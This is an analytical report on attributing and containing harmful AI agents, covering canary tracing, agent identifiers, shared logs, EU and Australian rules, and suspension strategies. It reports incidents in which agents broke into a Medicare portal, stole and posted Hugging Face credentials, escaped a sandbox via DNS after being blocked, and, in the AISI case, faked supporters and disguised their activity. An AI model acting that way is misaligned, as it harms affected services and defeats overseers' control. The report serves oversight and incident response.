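Without a signature, a victim may not know whom to ask. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes how the evidence is split between two parties. Someone who receives scam calls from an agent can hear what it says, but doesn't know which company's AI model it uses. The model's vendor logs what each account sends to the model, but can't see the calls. Even if the victim complains to the right vendor, the vendor has no efficient way to find the scam among its other sessions.

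The paper proposes to connect the two by planting recognisable signals, called canaries, in something the agent will read. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, does this on the victim's behalf:

1. The authority lists signals that would fit naturally into the conversation or web page. It secretly picks some at random and puts them where the agent will read them. If the agent accepts messages, the authority can simply reply to it. Otherwise, it has to predict where the agent will go next.
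2. The authority notes when the agent read the signals, and sends the signals and a short time window to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window and counts how many of the signals reached its model in each one.
4. The vendor ranks the sessions with enough matches and looks up their accounts. It can warn, slow down or suspend an account itself, or pass the results to the authority for further investigation.

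Suppose an unknown agent keeps sending false refund claims to the online shop. The shop's abuse team replies with an invented reference code, RMA-7T4Q19. If the agent passes the reply to its model, the code appears in the vendor's log next to the responsible account. In the paper's tests, a simple text search found every code planted in a conversation, as long as nothing altered the text on the way.

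Any long passage that only this agent received would serve the same purpose. So even after an agent has stopped, the shop might be able to trace it using an email the shop sent it earlier, if the vendor still has the log.

Codes work less well against an operator who expects to be traced, because the operator's software can alter incoming text before the model sees it. The paper instead proposes putting the signals in the meaning of the text, such as a caller's angry tone or the purpose of a web page. The agent needs some of this information to do its job, so removing it makes the agent less useful.

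The researchers tested this on three kinds of agent. The table shows results with five signals. A match required three of the five in conversations and four in the other two tests. In the last column, the operator knew every signal the authority might use, but not which ones it had picked.

| What the agent was doing | Marked items found | Unmarked items matched by mistake | Marked items found after the operator altered the text |
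|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 93.9% |
| Talking to people | 96.4% | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| Breaking into practice websites | 96.4% | 3.6% | 71.4% |

The operator's changes were most effective in conversations, probably because each signal appeared in fewer places than on a web page. With nine signals, the method still found 84.7% of the altered conversations. The changes also removed about a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which is likely to cause a scammer's agent to make mistakes.

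Even a low error rate can produce many mistaken matches. If 10,000 conversations were active during the time window, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 150 false matches alongside the one true match. Suspending all 150 accounts would not be a local response. A stricter test that requires six of nine signals to match cuts the error rate to 0.2%, or about 20 conversations, but finds the right one only 79% of the time. The authority could instead repeat the original test in later conversations and look for an account that matches every time. If the errors were independent, about two innocent accounts would match twice and almost none three times, while the right account would match all three times in about 90% of cases. In practice, though, the same innocent account might match repeatedly because its conversations are alike.

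The results come from computer-generated conversations, stored web pages and hacking exercises, so no vendor searched its real logs. In the web and hacking tests, the marked items were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

The method requires no cooperation from the agent or its operator, but vendors have to keep logs linked to accounts and agree to search them. The authority doesn't know in advance which vendor the agent uses, so it may have to ask them all, including companies that host open-source models. The search finds nothing if the right vendor refuses or has deleted its log, if the operator runs the model on their own computers, or if the authority can't get the signals to the agent. If the agent uses a stolen vendor account, even a perfect match identifies the victim of the theft.

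A successful search identifies a session as well as an account. If the false refund claims came from a malfunction, the vendor could stop that session and leave the operator's other agents running.

### Refusing agents without identifiers

Services can also give operators a reason to identify their agents. If a shop limits or refuses unidentified agents, operators who want their agents to shop there will get identifiers for them. Chan and colleagues suggest a mild version of this, a limit on requests from agents without an ID.

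Whether it works depends on how well the shop treats identified agents and how often it catches the others. Suppose it allows people *h* requests a minute, identified agents *a*, and unidentified agents *r* if it recognises them, which it does with probability *q*. An unidentified agent that passes as human gets *h*. An operator who wants as many requests as possible gains from identifying the agent if

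*a* > *qr* + (1 − *q*)*h*

If a shop allows people 100 requests a minute, identified agents 60 and recognised unidentified agents 10, an agent can make more requests on average by identifying itself when *q* is above about 44%. But if the shop blocks every identified agent, *a* is zero and an agent can always make more requests by not identifying itself. Perplexity faced a similar choice. Amazon had told the company that its AI products weren't allowed in the store, and a truthful user-agent string would have let Amazon block the assistant.

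*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often websites could recognise such agents. The researchers had six AI web agents visit test sites with various defences, including CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from software. Some agents got past every defence, but the researchers could distinguish all six from people, and from one another, by combining details of their network connections, requests and browsers. Attempts to disguise an agent often made it easier to recognise.

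This suggests that *q* could be high for well-known agents on websites that collect all these details, and much lower on websites that rely on standard defences. The researchers' examples of human visitors came from their own computers, so the study provides little evidence of how often a website would mistake an ordinary person for an agent. These details also distinguish one agent product from another, but probably not two customers' copies of the same product, so a website that used them to stop one harmful copy might have to block every copy of that product.

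Identifiers are easiest to require where only software connects. An API can already refuse any request without a key, so it could also require an instance identifier without affecting people browsing the web.

The choice is harder for a public website because its human visitors don't sign their requests either. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare's figures for June 2026 show that software made 57.4% of requests for web content and people made 42.6%. If a website with that mix received a million requests and mistook 1% of the human ones for unidentified agents, it would wrongly refuse 4,260 requests from people.

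Much of the software is useful too. Fayolle and colleagues mention programs that index pages for search engines, check that a website is working or test whether people with disabilities can use it. Some websites' rules already block more than their owners may want. A D3 Research study, reported by eCommerceNews, found broad rules that restricted agents acting for customers as well as programs collecting data to train AI models.

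Requiring everyone to identify themselves would stop agents from passing as human, but people could no longer browse anonymously. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* mentions that the company supports anonymous credentials, which let visitors prove something about themselves without revealing who they are. A website could use these credentials to admit visitors in good standing, but the credentials would be less help in finding who caused harm.

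A service can avoid some of these difficulties by requiring identification for risky actions instead of for every visit. The shop could let anyone browse its products but require a fresh confirmation from the account holder for orders above €1,000. This would apply to both people and agents, so the shop wouldn't need to tell them apart. The rule would not prevent many small orders, and it would fail if the agent could give the confirmation itself.

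## Who holds the records when agents act across organisations?

An agent's work often passes through several organisations, and each one records only the part it sees. Suppose Maria asks agent 0417 to find the renewal dates of her suppliers' contracts. The agent runs on one company's AI model and opens web pages with another company's browsing tool. One supplier's website doesn't show the dates, so 0417 guesses a password and starts downloading private contracts.

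The supplier's log shows downloads from the browsing company's internet address. The browsing company can see that the calls came from the account of Maria's employer. The model provider has the text the agent read and wrote, including its reasoning about the password, but may know the agent only as one conversation among thousands. The employer knows what Maria asked for and, if it labels its agents, which agent she asked.

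| Who | What it sees | Which agent? | Which operator? | Which task? | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier (the affected service) | Requests to its website | Only if requests carry an agent identifier | Only if requests identify the operator | No | Requests from the browsing company's address |
| Browsing company (the tool provider) | Calls to its tool, and the results | Only if each agent has its own credential | Yes, from the account | Only if calls carry a task number | All browsing through the employer's account |
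| Model provider | Prompts, outputs and reasoning | One conversation, if it can link the requests | Yes, from the account | Usually, from the prompts | That conversation, or the employer's whole account |
| Maria's employer (the operator) | Its instructions and its agents' logs | Yes, if it labels its agents | Yes | Yes | Agent 0417, Maria's task or all 1,000 agents |

The supplier is best placed to notice the harm, but its narrowest response is to block the browsing company's address, which also blocks that company's other customers. Before anyone can stop 0417 alone, the supplier has to ask the browsing company whose account made the calls, then ask Maria's employer which agent was using the account. If each takes a day to answer, the agent can keep downloading for two days. If the browsing company passed on an identifier with each request, the supplier could go straight to the employer.

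Records can also be disconnected within a single organisation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, warns that fragmented logs can obscure which component caused an error and notes that tools may operate outside the area an organisation monitors.

### Matching the evidence from the Hugging Face attack

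In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was the operator, provided the models, and hosted the package service that the agents used. Hugging Face was the affected service.

Hugging Face had good records of what the attacker did. Its log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). The company used AI agents to analyse the log, and within hours they reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The attacker appeared to be a system of agents working from many short-lived sandboxes. But Hugging Face didn't know which model the attacker's agents ran on, and it named no operator.

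OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. At that point, each company held part of the evidence without knowing it.

The connection came from a separate alert on 19 July about suspicious activity inside OpenAI. The investigation led to an account on another company's storage service, where OpenAI's agents had been leaving files. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. It had also found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package service.

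The hostname is probably the strongest of the three matches, because an outsider would have had much less reason to use OpenAI's internal package service. Someone else could have picked up the stolen credentials, since the agents had put some of them in public places. Other people could also have been using the storage account, since its login had leaked publicly before the agents found it. Together, the three matches left little doubt that OpenAI's agents were responsible, but they identified only the operator. Finding the individual agents required the much longer search through transcripts.

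Neither company explains when Hugging Face first saw the hostname or whether it could tell whose it was. Hugging Face's post on 16 July didn't include the hostname or the storage account. If it had included them, OpenAI could have searched its own records for them and perhaps made the connection up to four days sooner. But publishing such details shows an attacker what the investigators know and may cast suspicion on the owner of a hijacked account.

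A shared identifier could have saved more time. If the agents' requests had carried one that named OpenAI, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI by 13 July, when Hugging Face shut the agents out, a week before the companies made the connection. OpenAI might then have stopped the evaluation before 19 July, when agents read secrets from its own systems.

However, keeping an identifier attached to those requests would have been hard. The agents sent some of their traffic through a web testing service, a screenshot service and another customer's program on Modal, a cloud platform. Each of these services makes a new request, so the identifier disappears unless the service copies it. The agents also used other people's credentials, which would have pointed to the wrong source. OpenAI could have labelled all traffic leaving its research network, but it hadn't expected these agents to reach the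 internet.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It ran commands on the portal's server without an account or password and retrieved files that weren't public. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

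Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November to reconstruct what followed. The dates in the table are in Australian time, and the break-in happened on 18 June in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident after reviewing past training and evaluation runs | 54 |
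| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a weakness | 88 |

Hugging Face had noticed an attack but didn't know where it came from. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had records that showed the source, but nobody was looking for it. An identifier on the agent's requests would have raised an alarm only if Services Australia had a check that used it, such as a rule to flag any AI agent that opened non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why its own systems failed to detect the break-in.

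For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew that its own agent was responsible and which portal the agent had entered, but it didn't tell the agency, so this part of the delay had nothing to do with identifiers. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and accepts that it should have handled its response better. A reporting deadline would have been more useful than identifiers during this period. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives organisations 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data. That rule didn't cover this incident, but a similar limit would have required OpenAI to report it by about 15 August.

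OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for public tip-offs, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. A directory of security contacts might have prevented that delay. The news did not reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator until nine days after the email. That later delay was inside the government, and no agent identifier could have shortened it.

An identifier might have helped once staff had read the email, because they could have used it to find the agent's requests in the portal's own log. They had good reason to check the log themselves. The email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but OpenAI later said that the agent did retrieve credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The company may have learned more in the meantime. An agency that relied on the email alone might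 have left those credentials in use.

OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian agencies, and their logs may not have pointed to OpenAI either. At a crime statistics bureau, the agent used credentials that a public mapping tool supplies to visitors' browsers. At Victoria's health department, agents found and used an exposed access key. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents connected through outside browsing and download services, so the institute's log might show only those services' addresses, much like what the supplier could see of agent 0417.

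### The case against keeping and joining records

Recording everything and combining it in one place would make agents easier to trace, but it would also create new dangers, first to the people whose information the logs contain. The record of 0417's work would include Maria's request, the contracts the agent read and perhaps the password it guessed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agent systems are an attractive target because they gather prompts, company data and secret keys.

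Hugging Face faced a version of this problem when it analysed the attack. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands, so it ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Hugging Face saw it as a benefit that the attacker's data and the credentials in the log never left its systems. If a rule had required Hugging Face to copy its full log to a shared database, anyone who broke into that database could have stolen any credentials that still worked.

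Identifiers can also help attackers choose their targets. Suppose an identifier shows which build an agent runs, and an attacker knows that one build follows hidden instructions in documents. The attacker's website can show the instructions only to agents with that build and look harmless to everyone else, including security researchers. A shop could also recognise a wealthy company's agents and charge them more. A random identifier that only authorised parties can look up avoids this, but then a service that discovers a faulty build can't tell which agents run it without asking someone who can look up their identifiers.

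Finally, whoever combines the records gains power over everyone in them. An organisation that could combine the records of the supplier, the browsing company, the model provider and the employer could follow Maria's work from one service to another. A government could demand the combined records, and if the organisation also sold agents, it could use them to study its competitors. If it could also order suspensions, one mistaken match might cut Maria off from every service, whereas a mistake by a single platform would affect only her access to that platform.

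There are ways to reduce these dangers, and each one makes agents somewhat harder to trace.

**Hashed identifiers** hide names only if nobody can guess what was hashed. If Maria's employer hashes the numbers 0001 to 1000, anyone who knows the method can compute all 1,000 hashes and see which one belongs to 0417. The employer can prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation. Using a different key for each service also prevents tracking the agent from one service to another, but then only the employer can connect the services' records, as with the separate identifiers that South and colleagues describe.

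**Releasing records only after an incident** leaves each log with the organisation that made it. The supplier could ask the browsing company which account had made a particular download and receive the employer's contact details, without seeing anything else the employer had done. But someone has to notice the harm and ask, and in the Medicare case nobody would have done so for the first 54 days. Replies can also be slow. The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday, when a request for records might have waited until Monday. If the rule released only the records of suspected agents, investigators would also have no records of unaffected agents for comparison.

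**Short retention** limits how much a thief or a government can obtain. But if OpenAI had deleted the records of its runs after 30 days, the record of the Medicare break-in would have been gone by 19 July, more than three weeks before the company documented the incident. Services Australia would have needed to keep its own log for at least 83 days to check the email against it. A compromise is to delete the contents after 30 days but keep the time, the identifiers and the address of the service for longer. In the Medicare case, the remaining records would have shown that an OpenAI agent had visited the portal, but perhaps not that it had broken in.

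For most incidents, the best balance is probably to leave the logs where they are and agree in advance on who may ask which questions and how quickly others must answer. The supplier needs to know whom to contact and the employer needs to know which agent to stop, but neither needs a complete record of Maria's work. How long to keep the logs is harder to settle, because notice of an incident can come late. OpenAI took almost 12 weeks to tell Services Australia about the break-in.

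### What the law and official guidance require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk systems to be able to automatically record events that help people spot risks and monitor how the system is working. High-risk systems include those that sort job applications or help run critical infrastructure, but an agent that only files contracts would probably not count. A system's provider and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data-protection law, provide otherwise.

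These duties don't apply yet. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most of the rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

The AI Act doesn't explicitly require logs to distinguish one running copy of an agent from another. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, and who checked the results. For other high-risk systems, a company might comply with a log that combined the actions of 1,000 copies, as long as the log served the Act's purposes. But a regulator could reasonably decide that such a log doesn't make the system traceable enough.

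Under the GDPR, organisations may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and keep it only as long as that purpose requires. A company can still keep logs for investigating incidents, but it has to justify what it records. A hashed user identifier normally still counts as personal data for a company that can link it back to the user. An agent's instance number is easier to justify under the GDPR than the text of everything the agent has read, because the number by itself reveals little about anyone.

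The joint guidance comes closest to recommending instance-level records. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The non-binding guidance recommends that developers build each agent as "a distinct principal" with its own unique keys or certificates. It also recommends that organisations keep a registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it. Under the guidance, organisations should also record all exchanges between agents in unified audit logs, and keep a record of the chain of grants when one agent delegates to another.

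Some of the recommendations address problems that arose at OpenAI later that month and in July. The guidance warns against sharing keys between agents. It recommends running agents where they can't write to logs and having a person review any request to delete a log. But it doesn't specify whether two copies of the same agent count as two agents. The comparison with running agents suggests that they should, although a company could register its filing agent once, start 1,000 copies and believe it had followed the advice.

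The guidance also gives no retention period and would not require Maria's employer to answer a question from the supplier. It recommends extensive monitoring, including of prompts, memory and internal reasoning, but notes that much of this material may be repetitive or of little use for oversight. In a follow-up on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended logging agents' actions and outcomes and having a way to interrupt or halt them.

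None of these texts clearly requires records for each agent instance, and the two laws don't require one organisation to help another trace an agent. Australia may go further, since Information Age reports that the Medicare incident has strengthened the government's case for introducing AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI has promised to set up an Australian task force with independent experts, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Part of the task force's work will be to recommend how AI developers and governments can coordinate better.

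## What should a platform do before the source is known?

Finding the agent at fault can take days when the evidence is spread across several organisations. If the platform acts at once, it may have to suspend many innocent agents or risk suspending the wrong one. Waiting lets it learn more and restrict fewer agents, but the agent at fault may do more harm in the meantime.

### How much time is there?

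The table compares how quickly OpenAI's agents advanced in June and July 2026 with how quickly two organisations stopped agents after an alert. The first three rows come from the timeline in OpenAI's August report.

| What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Agents obtained an administrator token for the package service, then created a new administrator account (26 June) | 13 minutes |
| Agents made a Hugging Face machine reveal its secrets, then posted working credentials on the message board (11 July) | 26 minutes |
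| Agents ran code on one Hugging Face machine, then gained administrator access to several clusters of machines (11–12 July) | Under 13 hours |
| The UK AI Security Institute received an alert, then ended all its evaluation runs (28 July) | Within 1 hour |
| OpenAI received an alert, then stopped one training run (20 September) | About 2.5 hours |

A one-hour response would have been fast enough to interrupt the third advance but not the first two. Those two matter because a new account or a copied password still works after the agent that obtained it has stopped. If a platform suspends the right agent after half an hour, other agents may already be able to continue its work.

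The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents attack them, in 122 runs with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving one test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

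Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where developers share code. AISI then stopped all related evaluations, isolated the relevant machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models. It worked out which runs had caused trouble only afterwards, by scanning the transcripts with software and having experts read them. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one used GPT-5.6 Sol.

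If AISI had stopped only the run that set off the alert, any of the other nine that were still active would have continued. Stopping the 43 Mythos 5 runs would have covered nine of the ten. But staff couldn't have known either figure within the first hour, and ending 122 test runs was a small loss compared with the harm an agent on the open internet might do.

The one-hour figure is measured from the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. A diagram from AISI's technical paper, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows that the main attack lasted 34.5 hours. The attack failed largely because the project's human maintainer refused the malicious change, even after the agent had created fake people to vouch for it. AISI accepts that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have caught the behaviour sooner, and is now introducing it. In this case, detecting the activity sooner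 would have saved far more time than locating its source faster.

### Pausing unless the alert is false

OpenAI's new procedure limits how long staff can investigate before they act. Its monitoring system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If those staff can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An hour could therefore pass between the activity surfacing and the pause. SecurityWeek reports that the monitoring is mandatory for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% of the computing power spent on running the models it monitors.

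The rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. After the alert on 27 June, they would have had to pause ExploitGym unless they could show that the activity was harmless.

Such a strict rule makes sense when pausing does little harm. Suppose a pause does 100 units of harm and letting a real attack continue does 10,000. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1%. If the platform's agents work for paying customers, pausing them might do 5,000 units of harm, and the chance would have to exceed 50%.

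The first public test of the procedure went badly. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post without internet access. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that a web proxy blocked the agent's first attempt to contact a public chatbot. The agent then found a route through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and tried it with a simple question about France. It then sent 18 more requests for help with its task.

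TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If the alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule to apply, this was about two hours too late. The alert concerned a single run, so OpenAI had already located the source but failed to isolate it promptly.

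Stopping that run would not have been enough. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI later found other agents that had reached outside services through DNS, and that the monitoring system had underrated the seriousness of some of these cases. OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system with further simulated attacks. It widened the pause because any of those agents might have used the gap in the network.

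### How strong must a suspicion be?

Suppose a platform has a suspect but isn't certain. The following rule is only an illustration, but it shows what the decision depends on.

*n* agents share an account, and exactly one of them is the source of the harm. Suspending one agent until the investigation ends costs *c*. The main suspect is the source with probability *p*. If the platform suspends only the suspect and is wrong, the source goes on to do harm worth *H*. The expected costs are

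suspend the suspect alone: *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*

suspend everyone: *nc*

The first is lower when

*p* > 1 − *c*(*n* − 1)/*H*

Suppose *c* is 1 for each of the file-storage customer's 1,000 agents. If *H* is 5,000, the threshold is 1 − 999/5,000, or about 0.80, so the platform should suspend the suspect alone only if it is at least 80% sure. If *H* is 500, the threshold is below zero, so suspending the suspect alone is better at any probability. Even if the suspect is not the source, the total loss is 501, compared with 1,000 for suspending all the agents.

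The threshold is much higher for small groups. With four agents and an *H* of 5,000, it is 99.94%, because suspending only one agent keeps just three others running. The best failure-attribution methods identify the right agent about 70% of the time. At that accuracy, suspending one agent is better than suspending all four only if *H* is below 10.

A platform can also suspend some of the agents, or none. Suspending one agent prevents an expected harm equal to *H* times the probability that the agent is the source, so it is worthwhile if that product exceeds *c*. If *H* is 500, the probability has to be above 0.2%. An agent picked at random from 1,000 has a probability of 0.1%, so without any evidence the platform would do better to leave them all running while it investigates. Logs that can't identify the source may still rule out most of the agents. If they show that only 50 agents opened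 the deleted folder, each of those has a probability of 2%, so the platform should suspend all 50 and leave the other 950 running.

The rule leaves out a lot. It treats *H* as fixed, although the harm depends on how quickly the platform notices that it has suspended the wrong agent. It assumes that there is a single source and that suspending it ends the harm. It also requires a realistic *p*, but an investigator who has just found a plausible suspect may be overconfident. Finally, the platform doesn't bear all the harm. If it loses little when a customer's agents stand idle but could face a lawsuit over deleted files, it will tend to suspend too many agents.

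### Finding the source by halving

A platform can sometimes find the source even if its logs can't tell the agents apart, as long as someone can suspend the agents separately. For example, the file-storage customer might run each agent in its own software container while all 1,000 use the same key. The storage platform sees only the key, but the customer can pause any container it chooses. Together, they could search as follows:

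1. The customer suspends half of the agents, and the platform watches whether the deletions stop.
2. If the deletions stop, the source is among the suspended agents. If they continue, it is among those still running. Either way, half of the agents are cleared and can work normally.
3. The customer suspends half of the remaining candidates, and so on until one is left.

This takes about 10 rounds, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves roughly one. The customer suspends 500 agents in the first round, 250 in the second, 125 in the third and so on, for a total of about 1,000 agent-rounds (one agent suspended for one round). Suspending all 1,000 agents for ten rounds would total 10,000 agent-rounds.

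The source has an even chance of being in the half left running each time, so the harm continues in about five of the ten rounds. Halving therefore suits frequent, minor harm better than a single disastrous act.

If the platform already has a suspect, it can test that agent first. If the suspect is the source 70% of the time, the search takes one round in those cases and 11 in the rest, or four on average. The harm continues in just under two rounds on average, down from five.

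Halving can go wrong when the harm is intermittent. Suppose the source deletes a folder at random times, once every ten minutes on average. In a round of *t* minutes, the chance that it deletes nothing even though it is running is e^(−*t*/10). The platform would then conclude that the source was among the suspended agents, and clear it. The chance of getting through all ten rounds without this mistake is

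(1 − ½e^(−*t*/10))^10

The chance of finding the right agent is only about 13% with ten-minute rounds. It rises to 78% with half-hour rounds and 99% with one-hour rounds, but a search with one-hour rounds takes ten hours. The platform can check the result by suspending only the agent it has found and seeing whether the deletions stop. If they don't, it has to start again.

The search fails in a different way when there is more than one source. If two agents are deleting files, there is about a 50% chance that the first split puts one in each half. The deletions then continue, so the platform wrongly clears the suspended half. The source in that half goes back to work and keeps deleting files in every later round, whichever agents the customer suspends, so the search almost certainly ends with an innocent agent. To avoid this, the customer can suspend each half in turn. If the deletions continue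 both times, there are at least two sources, and the customer can search the halves separately. If a single fault affects dozens of agents, suspending half of them will only reduce the rate of harm, and the platform would do better to look for what the affected agents have in common.

Agents may also react to the test. When people publicly challenged the main agent in the AISI incident, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It had also left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. If GitHub had suspended this agent's access for an hour and watched, another agent might have carried on from one of those accounts, making the suspended agent appear innocent. An agent could also stop misbehaving when it noticed that others had disappeared, then resume after the test.

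Some harm continues after the source is suspended because the source has already set it in motion. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends that organisations have a tested procedure for halting an agent, revoking its credentials and cancelling its queued actions. The customer should do all three in each round of a search. Otherwise, a deletion that the source scheduled before its suspension could still run, and the platform could wrongly clear the source.

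### Three policies

A platform that doesn't know the source can wait to act until it finds it, suspend the most likely suspect, or hold all agents briefly and release them as it clears them. Suppose holding one of the 1,000 agents for an hour causes a loss of 1 unit, and the investigation takes an hour. The most likely suspect has a 70% chance of being the source, which may be optimistic for such a large group. Under the third policy, the platform clears agents at a steady rate and releases each one immediately, so it holds 500 on average. The table shows the expected total loss.

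| Harm per hour while the source runs | Wait and locate | Suspend the best suspect | Hold everyone, release those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 500 |
| 100 | 100 | 31 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,501 | 500 |

Waiting is best only when the harm is about as small as the loss from a single suspension. Suspending the suspect is best in the middle row, and a general hold is best when the harm is severe. If the investigation took ten hours, every figure would be ten times as large, but the options would rank the same. Harm often speeds up, though, as it did when the agents attacking Hugging Face gained more access. That favours an early hold, because a hold in the first hour can still prevent the worst of the harm.

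How well the third policy works depends on how the platform clears agents. It could begin with those that had no access to the deleted folder or weren't running at the time. It could release others with limited permissions, such as permission to read files but not delete them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI approved the return of models one workload at a time, with network restrictions and extra monitoring.

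A careless check can clear the agent that caused the harm. In September, some DNS alerts were misleading because of how OpenAI's system interpreted them. Mediafax reports that when an agent didn't get the information it sought, the system sometimes took this as a sign that the agent had failed to reach the outside, even though requests had gone out. A platform should decide whether to clear an agent based on what it sent, whether or not it received anything useful.

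A platform can hold a single session rather than a whole account, as when OpenAI's monitoring pauses an agent for its user to review. The user is often well placed to clear the agent, since they know what they asked for. A hold only works if the agent can resume where it stopped. AISI ended its runs, which was reasonable for tests it could repeat, but ending an agent halfway through paying a company's staff could leave some of them unpaid.

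A hold is also easier to start than to end. OpenAI's September pause had conditions for ending but no end date. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI as saying that all inference for its most capable models would remain stopped until the company had hardened its systems further. A research organisation can accept an open-ended pause more easily than a platform that thousands of businesses use every day.

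### Irreversible harm, essential services and appeals

Irreversible harm raises *H*, so the platform must be surer of its suspect before acting on that agent alone. If a wrong guess could kill someone, the threshold is close to 1 and the platform should stop every agent that might be the source. For lesser harms, the platform can often make the damage reversible in advance. Suppose the storage platform keeps deleted files in a recycle bin for 30 days, which reduces *H* from 5,000 to 500. It no longer needs to be 80% sure before it suspends one agent and leaves the other 999 running. Similarly, the payment company could delay large refunds for an hour. Delaying risky actions can therefore partly make up for poor identifiers, though a platform can't recall a secret once an agent has published it.

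A general hold does more damage when some of the agents provide essential services. Suppose ten of the 1,000 agents retrieve patients' records for hospitals, and suspending one of these causes a loss of 200 instead of 1. Holding all 1,000 then causes a loss of 2,990. With an *H* of 5,000, the threshold for suspending an ordinary suspect alone falls from 80% to about 40%. A better option is to hold the other 990 and leave the ten running. If every agent is equally likely to be the source, there is a 1% chance that it is one of the ten, so leaving them running adds an expected harm of 50 but avoids a loss of 2,000.

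An attacker who knew about the exemption would try to take over one of those ten agents, and operators would have a reason to describe ordinary work as essential. The platform should therefore decide before an incident which agents qualify, and have a person approve those agents' riskiest actions during the hold.

Appeals can reduce the harm from a mistaken suspension. In the formula, *c* is the harm from a suspension that ends with the investigation. If a wrongly suspended customer can't be reinstated, as with the identifiers that OpenAI can't unblock, the harm is much greater and the platform should require stronger evidence before it acts. An appeal can also help locate the source, because the customer may have logs that the platform lacks. The platform still needs to check those logs against its own, since the operator of the harmful agent can appeal too.

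For short holds, an automatic time limit protects customers better than a review, because a review that takes a week can't help someone whose agents are held for an hour. Under the limit, the agents resume unless a staff member extends the hold and records why. If holds last for days, someone who wasn't involved in the original decisions should review them, starting with those where customers lose the most while they wait.
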